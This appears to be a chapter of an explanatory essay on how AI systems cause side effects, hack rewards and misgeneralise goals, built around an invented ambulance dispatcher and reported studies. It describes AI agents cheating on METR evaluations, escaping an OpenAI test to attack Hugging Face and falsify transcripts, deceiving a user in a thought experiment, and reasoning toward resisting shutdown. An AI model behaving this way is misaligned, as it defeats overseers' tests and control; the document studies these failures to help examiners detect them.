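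Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the system could earn under extra reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Spilled paint hinders nearly every goal that involves a clean factory floor, so a few arbitrary extra rewards may be enough to detect the spill. Turner and colleagues generated their extra rewards at random, and five were enough on the crate test described below.

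They compared the methods in five small grid worlds:

| Side effect in the test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedges a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumps into a person walking past | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disables its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescues a vase, then lets it break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocks a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

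The agents with penalties had a perfect model of their world and planned nine steps ahead. A version of AUP that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains in reachability as well as losses, so the table isn't evidence that counting goals works better than counting states.

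In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in a much larger setting, SafeLife. In this game, which has billions of possible states, an agent builds or removes patterns of cells while other patterns, which its reward ignores, grow nearby. On the hardest of four tasks, the penalised agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. On another task it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. On a third it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and a simpler penalty for making any change removed more. The same 61% reduction in a service's fatal crashes would still leave some fatal crashes. When the researchers made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

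### What to compare with

Part of the difference in these results comes from the baseline, the formal version of the examiner's "world without the system". One obvious baseline, the state of the world when the system starts, counts every later change against the system, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, agents took the dish off the belt under both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure. In an operating theatre, a robot with the same penalty could gain by stopping the surgeon from making the first cut.

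The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the system had never acted. It accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as hungry customers eating food, but it causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In the rescue test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Many of the agents penalised for such deviations collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a machine rewarded for restarting a heart could reduce its penalty by stopping the heart again.

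To remove this incentive, Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system is penalized once for each change, at the time it acts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline. However, the system gains nothing by cleaning up after itself. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. A dispatcher that borrowed a neighbour's last ambulance would likewise have no reason to send it back.

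### When doing nothing is what kills

Each baseline that relies on inaction assumes that inaction is safe. Amodei and colleagues noted early on that a robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if the robot suddenly stops moving. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Because the baseline includes that crash, the penalty ignores any harm the crash would have caused. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), a baseline of stopping leads to harm in any task that requires continuous action and is dangerous to interrupt.

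Life support is such a task. A program that controls a ventilator might earn reward for a high level of oxygen in the patient's blood. Higher air pressure can raise the oxygen level, but too much injures the lungs, and the reward doesn't count that injury. With the inaction baseline, the program compares the patient's current state with what would have happened if it had never supplied any air, in which case the patient would have died within the first few minutes. Keeping the patient alive is therefore a deviation, and a measure that counts every change, as AUP's does, will penalise it continually. If a minute of good oxygen earns 1 point and the penalty for the deviation is 3 points, the program scores −2 for every minute of ventilation and 0 for every minute after the patient dies.

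The stepwise baseline fails differently. To catch delayed effects, the program has to compare the future that follows its action with the future that follows doing nothing, assuming in both cases that it does nothing from then on. The patient dies within minutes in both futures, so injured lungs make hardly any difference between them, and the penalty is close to zero. The program could injure the patient for a little more oxygen, which is the kind of side effect the penalty was meant to prevent.

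Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. Even a normally safe manoeuvre can be the wrong default, as it was when Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. For the dispatcher, the old human rules are a reasonable candidate. Long shifts would then count as a deviation, because the human dispatchers sent crews home on time. But the measure would not penalise the new system for allowing any deaths that the old rules caused, and if it counted every change, it would penalise the system for preventing them.

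A deeper problem is that these penalties rely on the world already being roughly as people want it, so that a random change is more likely to hurt than help. This is plausible for an office with vases in it, but when an ambulance is called for someone whose heart has stopped, that person's situation is already about as bad as it can be. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Providing this requires much of the same work as writing a complete objective. Impact penalties therefore seem best suited to systems that can safely stop, such as cleaning robots and warehouse machines.

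### Agents that act through software

Most language-model agents have no penalty of this kind. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested agents for side effects or put a guard between the agent and its tools. One such guard, POLAR, blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that can run commands on a computer do damage while completing ordinary tasks. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another without duplicating them if it runs twice. The agent's script avoids duplicates by emptying the first file after copying it. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost the original.

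To build the test, the researchers started with 200 harmless programming tasks, each with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. A language model slightly reworded each request and wrote a second program to check for one specific harm. It tried again, up to five times, until the agent under study both completed the task and caused the harm. This produced 1,046 tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that two language models rated highest. They then gave these to four stronger agents that had not been used to build the test.

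| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Every task in the test had already led a weaker agent to do harm, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents do damage in normal use. Human reviewers also judged only 84% of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid. On the other hand, each check covers a single harm, so the percentages leave out any others. The four agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, so an examiner who looked only at task success would have approved them all.

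*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary rate of unauthorised changes. It describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with an explicit list of the changes the user has authorised. The tasks still contain traps, such as a meeting with outside guests who would receive an unwanted notice if it moved. Eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%.

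Ambiguous requests account for much of this. When a request could refer to either of two emails, for example, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask. That looks more like failing to check what the user meant than like ignoring everything else. The robot and the vase are more like cases where the model fulfils a clear request but also changes something it shouldn't, which happened in 4.1% of the successful runs on unambiguous tasks. Success at the task was again a poor indicator of whether a model would make unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5%.

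Neither test involved physical harm, and the office tasks measured only whether a change was authorised. Whether an agent's changes could kill someone depends on what it has access to. A hospital might ask an agent to remove duplicate patient records, and the agent might delete the copy that mentions a penicillin allergy. The records would look tidier, but a nurse could then give the patient a fatal dose of penicillin. In the office tests, unauthorised changes were about twice as common where records were linked or spread across several tools as where they stood alone, and medical records are usually linked. But hospitals also restrict access and have pharmacists check prescriptions, so the office rates may not apply there.

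The damage also occurs outside tests. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed incidents with coding agents and found data loss in 31.1% of them, though this is a share of known failures rather than of all uses. Software damage can be reversed in ways that physical damage can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system designed to let agents notice and repair hidden damage, such as deleted source files. A hospital could restore the deleted allergy record in the same way, but this would help the patient only if it happened before the nurse gave the penicillin.

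## Looking for strategies nobody planned

Unlike a side effect, reward hacking defeats the purpose of the task. To find it in advance, an examiner has to think of strategies the designers didn't, but a training program usually tries far more strategies than any person could.

### How a search finds a loophole

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use *evolutionary algorithms*. These algorithms typically make many copies of a program with small random changes, score each copy, and make new copies of the best scorers. Because selection depends only on the score and not on what the researcher meant by it, a change that raises the score survives whether it solves the problem or avoids it, and avoiding the problem is often simpler.

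One such algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty software by breeding versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly, and tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of text files. One version deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores.

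Both solutions are correct by the written objective. They look absurd only to someone who knows what sorting is for, and nobody had put that knowledge into the tests. Experts leave such things out because they can't imagine anyone needing to be told. In another story, an algorithm designed an excellent optical system in which one lens was over 20 metres thick.

In a more dangerous example from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the software slows the plane by varying the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

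He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. It could store the force on the plane only up to a limit, and larger values rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does. The successful controllers braked so violently that the force exceeded this limit, and the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no stress on the pilot. On a real carrier, a controller like this would almost certainly have killed the pilot.

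An examiner who read only Feldt's scoring formula would have approved it, because it rewarded low stress on the pilot, which people want. The loophole was an error in the simulator that only a huge force could trigger, so exploiting it for a better score made the controller more dangerous.

### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could ever mislead a search. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward and true reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

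$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the score never makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because at worst it ignores the kitchen. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

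That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but unhackable scores become much rarer once a policy can choose at random, as the invented dispatcher shows. At the risks assumed earlier, a patient has a 98% chance of surviving if the ambulance comes within 8 minutes, 97% if it comes somewhat late and 90% after a very long wait. The score is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the other two, so it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the dispatcher tosses a coin between arriving on time and arriving very late, the average score is 0.5 and the patient has a 94% chance of surviving. Always arriving somewhat late scores 0, but gives a 97% chance. The coin toss therefore scores higher, as would any gamble with some chance of arriving on time, although the patient is worse off unless that chance is above 87.5%. A dispatcher with many patients takes the same gamble whenever it reaches some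 of them in time by abandoning others.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The same is true when only policies with nearly the best possible score are considered. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

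A system will not necessarily hack a hackable reward, so the result is less worrying than it sounds. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which some policy with a low score would have very good results. For example, a reward for washing dishes would give a low score to a robot that solved climate change instead, but nobody would consider this a flaw in the reward. Nearly every objective fails the test, so it does little to identify the dangerous ones.

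Laidlaw and colleagues fault a proxy only if maximising it gives worse results than ordinary behaviour, a definition that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as less strict. An examiner can use the theorem as a reason to look for loopholes in every objective, and the comparison with ordinary behaviour to help decide whether a loophole matters.

### The boat and the drone

Krakovna and colleagues published a long list of reward hacking cases in 2020. In one well-known case, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI described in 2016, a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was based on the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets. The researchers assumed that the boat would have to race to collect points. Instead, the trained boat circled through the same three targets and never finished the race.

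Unlike Feldt's controllers, the boat did not exploit a software bug. The game's scoring worked well enough for human players, who want to win the race and treat the points as a bonus. But a program trained only on the points is not rewarded for finishing the race.

The most famous lethal example is a story about events that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* reports that the drone earned points for destroying missiles, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for getting in the way. In the second half of the story, which Aviacionline quotes, the drone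 destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone earns 7 points if it obeys and 10 if it kills the operator first. A 5-point penalty for killing the operator would make obeying the better of those two options, but the drone could still earn 10 points by destroying the tower.

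The story spread quickly. On 2 June 2023 the Society stated in a notice added to its website that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military (quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). Tuquero (2023) reports in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* that Hamilton said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way. But he stood by the reasoning. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

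The story is plausible only if the scoring treats the operator's silence as permission or still awards points for forbidden strikes. Someone could write such a rule by accident. If the drone earned points only for strikes the operator had approved, killing the operator would end its supply of points. The simulator would also have to include the operator as something a missile can hit, and the drone would have to try this during training. The story is a fair illustration of reward hacking, but it is not evidence that a drone has done this or of how often one would.

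### Stopping the ambulance clock

Until now the invented dispatcher could only decide where ambulances go. Suppose the service also lets it downgrade or close a call, as a human dispatcher might when a second caller reports that the unconscious man on the bench was only asleep. The score counts only calls that are in the life-threatening category at the end. The system can therefore avoid a failure by downgrading or closing a call that is about to miss the 8-minute limit.

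In the earlier example, the spread-out ambulances reach 76 of 100 patients in time and the other 24 somewhat late. Suppose the dispatcher downgrades those 24 calls in the eighth minute, which sends them to the back of the queue, so those patients wait a very long time.

| | Categories left alone | Late calls downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that count towards the score | 100 | 76 |
| Reached within 8 minutes | 76 | 76 |
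| Score | 76% | 100% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.24 | 3.92 |

The score is perfect, but expected deaths rise by 75%. Closing calls could be worse, because a dispatcher that closes a call whenever the line goes silent will drop many misdialled calls but also some from patients who have just lost consciousness.

Training could produce this strategy without anything like an intention to cheat. A reinforcement learner tries actions, and some of its early downgrades would by chance fall on calls that were about to be late. Each of these would raise the score, so downgrades in the eighth minute would become more common.

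Forbidding downgrades would stop this, but it would also send crews to men who are only asleep on benches. It would be better to score each call by the category it had when somebody answered the phone, so that a late call still counts as late after a downgrade. Someone other than the dispatcher then has to set that first category, because otherwise the dispatcher could assign a lower one from the start.

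English ambulance services faced a similar score, and some also gamed it. From 2002 to 2005 the government gave them annual star ratings, and a service that reached fewer than 65% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes could expect zero stars. Managers had reason to worry about this, because six of the 12 hospitals with zero stars in 2001 lost their chief executives. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, the number of services that met the target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes rose from 3 in 2000–2001 to 26 in 2004–2005. Less urgent calls had no 8-minute target in the ratings, and the share of them reached within 8 minutes hardly improved.

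Some of the improvement was false. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reports that inspectors found altered response times in a third of the services they visited, which raised recorded performance by 2% to 6%. A later government audit found that six services had misreported their times for the most serious calls, according to The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'reported 999 response times incorrectly'*. The audit covered 31 services, some of which had not started the clock when the emergency call came in, according to Zenopa's *Ambulance trusts ‘fail to meet response times’* (2006), a brief news item.

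A service can also change how it works to meet a target, without altering its records. The National Audit Office's *Ambulance infographic* (2017) describes a general consensus that too much focus on response times had led to inefficient behaviour. In 2015–16, the share of cases in which an ambulance set out but was stood down before reaching the scene ranged from 4% to 46% across services. Sending several vehicles to one call and recalling all but the nearest would produce a high share, and would tie up crews that other patients might need.

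In these human cases, people changed times in the records afterwards, which hid delays but didn't cause them, whereas the dispatcher causes delays by downgrading waiting patients. The people who altered records also seem to have stopped after a few percentage points, perhaps because large changes would have looked suspicious, but nothing would make the dispatcher stop at 82%.

The English record also supports keeping targets. The inspectors found that pressure to meet the target had contributed to significant improvements, and alterations of 2% to 6% are too small to explain why the lowest result for any service rose from 42% to 68%. *Hitting and missing targets* argues that people would hardly take a measure seriously if they had no incentive to game it, so defences against gaming should be part of its design. A trained dispatcher needs such defences too, though its designers should expect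 a more thorough search for whatever the defences miss.

### Language models that cheat on tests

The research non-profit METR measures language models by their *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

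The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore underestimate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. The cheating rate may depend on the test's instructions as well as on the model.

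Other models have cheated too. METR had already reported in 2025 that new models changed the code that scored them or copied reference answers. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of 8 hours or more involved cheating. This figure covers only successes on hard tests, so it doesn't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

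In July 2026, cheating by AI agents on an OpenAI cybersecurity test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A security expert quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* said roughly 200 of the test problems were impossible. Agents could score on those problems only by cheating. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate, but they obtained both. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

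OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators found that the agents had been trying to make an automated scoring system accept false answers, and that the attack became part of their research into how to do so. On this reading, the agents targeted Hugging Face as a source of information about the test, not out of hostility.

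This account of the agents' motives is tentative. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. The agents had also worked out how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. Even a complete record would not show whether the agents had learned to pursue high scores in general or something else that led to the same behaviour.

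The attack was extreme, but there were other incidents. By August, METR had documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*.

### What would make a hack lethal

Most known cases of reward hacking injured nobody. Feldt's aircraft existed only in a simulator, the boat was in a game, and the language models were attacking computers. Such a strategy becomes lethal when somebody's life depends on what the score was supposed to measure and nobody notices in time that the score doesn't reflect it.

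Suppose a hospital supplier asks a coding agent to fix a ventilator alarm that goes off too often. The supplier's tests play recordings of patients who are breathing normally and check that the alarm stays silent. The agent switches the alarm off. Every test passes, and the nurses are pleased that the false alarms have stopped. Then one night a patient's tube comes loose and no alarm sounds. As in the empty list example, the agent passed the tests without fixing the problem. A single test with a loose tube would have exposed this, but the supplier was thinking about false alarms.

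A high score adds to the danger because it can discourage people from looking for a problem. Feldt investigated because his results looked too good, but a company under pressure to release a product might have accepted them. An attack on computers could also kill people if it interrupted medical care. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a test. If a similar search had led them to a hospital's servers, it could have put patients at risk even though harming them was not the goal.

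### Detecting reward hacking

An implausibly good score is the easiest warning sign to check for, but it appears only when the loophole is large. People would notice if a dispatch system's score suddenly reached 100%, but they would see a rise from 76% to 81% as a success, even if the system had achieved it by moving every ambulance into the city.

Watching what a system does often reveals more than its score does. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some grew into tall towers and stood still. He changed the score to the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest, and some scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads toppling over and swinging their feet into the air.

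Watching a system may not reveal an unplanned strategy if the observer sees only what the score is based on. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A second camera would probably have revealed this. Evaluators can check the dispatcher in a similar way by following patients through hospital and death records, which it can't alter by closing a call.

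Developers can also use the search as a test. Feldt's accident helped inspire a branch of software engineering that uses evolutionary search to find bugs. An ambulance service could train its dispatcher in a simulator to find loopholes, close each one and train again, but it would not know how many were left. When William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. His physicist collaborators corrected their model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

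Selecting systems with a separate safety test can produce systems that pass without being safe, as Charles Ofria found with self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose because the test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After he varied the inputs, programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. If the ambulance service keeps retraining its dispatcher until the dispatcher passes a safety test, passing becomes part of the objective, so the service also needs to monitor the dispatcher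 in use.

Developers can read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol on this reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR also found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Without deep access to the developer's internal systems, outsiders can't tell whether a fall in detected cheating means that a model cheats less or hides it better.

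Amodei and colleagues suggested setting trip wires, which are deliberate loopholes that raise an alarm when a system uses them, though a capable system might avoid the planted loopholes and use others. Impossible tasks can also reveal unplanned strategies. The ambulance service could add simulated calls that no vehicle could reach within 8 minutes. Any policy that avoids a recorded failure on those calls has found a way to meet the time target without reaching the patient in time, and the log would show how. This test would not catch the dispatcher that abandons rural patients, because that policy lets the calls it can't reach in time count as failures. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to give impossible tasks to agents that can act through a computer network only in environments they can't escape.

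## Checking which goal the system learned and what it does to keep pursuing it

Even if the ambulance service closes every loophole and rewards its dispatcher for exactly what people want, the number of patients who survive, the dispatcher can still misgeneralise. It can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

The simulator uses records from ten dry years, when the busiest road was always the one along the river, past the flats where most emergencies happened. Traffic sensors report every minute and emergencies are rare, so the dispatcher picks up the traffic pattern first and learns to keep its ambulances near the busiest road. When the river floods, drivers switch to a bypass over the hills, where hardly anyone lives, and the dispatcher moves the ambulances there too.

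If 30 people in the flats call for help, crews at the edge of the water could reach all of them somewhat late. At the risks assumed earlier, that means 0.9 expected deaths. Crews on the bypass arrive after a very long wait, and expected deaths rise to 3. Write $J_{\text{dry}}$ and $J_{\text{flood}}$ for a policy's expected number of survivors in the two kinds of weather. The trouble is that

$$J_{\text{dry}}(\pi_{\text{traffic}})=J_{\text{dry}}(\pi_{\text{need}}),\qquad J_{\text{flood}}(\pi_{\text{traffic}})<J_{\text{flood}}(\pi_{\text{need}}).$$

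More records from dry years would not help, because the two policies earn the same reward in all of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that which policy the system learns then depends on chance, such as a network's random starting values, and on *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions before others. The paper calls a gap between what designers want and the objective they write a failure of *outer alignment*. The flood deaths come from what it calls a failure of *inner alignment*, a gap between the written objective and the system's behaviour.

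### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

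To test whether the agent had learned to run right or to run to the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, the component that predicts future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's actions and the critic's predictions suggested different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin. An examiner who looked only at the predictions would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

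The success rate can also mislead an examiner by suggesting partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In another maze, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to focus on finding keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

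Shah and colleagues describe a more harmful case that nobody had designed to go wrong. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward. Because it was good at following, it did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

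Another of their agents collected apples, and picked up shields while monsters were around. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't. Running a system for longer than it ran in training can therefore be enough to expose a wrong goal.

These experiments on goal misgeneralisation took place in games, so they don't show it causing a death. Shah and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which it could. An assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user called Alice. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but it persuades her to eat out by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Many of Shah and colleagues' real examples were also deliberately constructed, and they say these provide little information about how likely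 the problem is in practice.

### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong score or a lost skill

A death in the flood could have at least three explanations, which would leave different traces:

| | Reward hacking | Misgeneralised goal | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the written objective | High | Low | Low |
| Behaviour | Competent | Competent, but aimed at something else | Erratic or stuck |
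| What the dispatcher might do | Record unreached patients as safe | Keep crews close to the traffic | Send crews into deep water |

To use the first row, the examiner has to calculate the score in the new situation, which perhaps nobody did while the system was in use. The score separates the first column from the other two because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, a system that exploits a flawed reward scores well on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly.

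Competence is harder to judge. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is plainly a loss of skill. For less obvious cases, they suggest asking whether a little extra training would make the system do the intended task well. The service could train the dispatcher on a few simulated floods. If the dispatcher quickly learned to keep crews at the edge of the water, it already had the skill and was using it for something else.

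Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. It compares how probable the observed behaviour $\tau$ would be for an agent pursuing some goal $R$ and for a mechanical policy $d$ with no goal, averaging over many possible goals and policies with the weights $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

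If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two, the system has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and a probability of 0.07 that a policy that had memorised a route and got lost was doing so. The calculation becomes impossible in large environments, so an examiner of a real dispatcher would have to rely on experiments like the one with the permeable wall.

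Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally.

It can also be unclear whether the objective was right. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative regardless of harm. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that answer, in which case the objective itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave this open. To decide, the examiner needs the raters' instructions as well as the model's answer.

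The obvious remedy is more varied training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze where the reward had always been in the top right corner, however, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the reward over quite a large area. Designers also have to think of the right kind of variety, and one who thought of adding floods to the simulator would probably have found the problem anyway.

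Shah and colleagues also discuss training several systems and asking a human to decide whenever they disagree. This would work in the flood example if at least one dispatcher had learned to follow need. But if traffic is easier to learn, all of them may have learned to follow traffic. They would then choose the same wrong road, and no human would be asked to decide.

### Why different goals might lead to the same steps

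A system that has learned a wrong goal is more dangerous if it also resists correction. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to do so, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The core of the argument has four steps:

1. The system chooses between plans by how well they serve its goal.
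2. If someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, it will do nothing more for the present one.
3. Staying on and keeping its goal therefore help with almost any goal, and so do money, computing power and access to other systems.
4. A capable system has a reason to secure these things, unless its goal contains a stronger reason not to.

A system could have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without fearing death. Suppose a much more capable dispatcher, starting at midnight, earns a point for every hour its crews spend near the busiest road, and its supervisor plans to switch it off at noon. It would have 12 points by then, but could have 24 by the next midnight if it locked the supervisor out. The dispatcher in the flood can't do this, because it only assigns ambulances and its simulator contained no supervisor.

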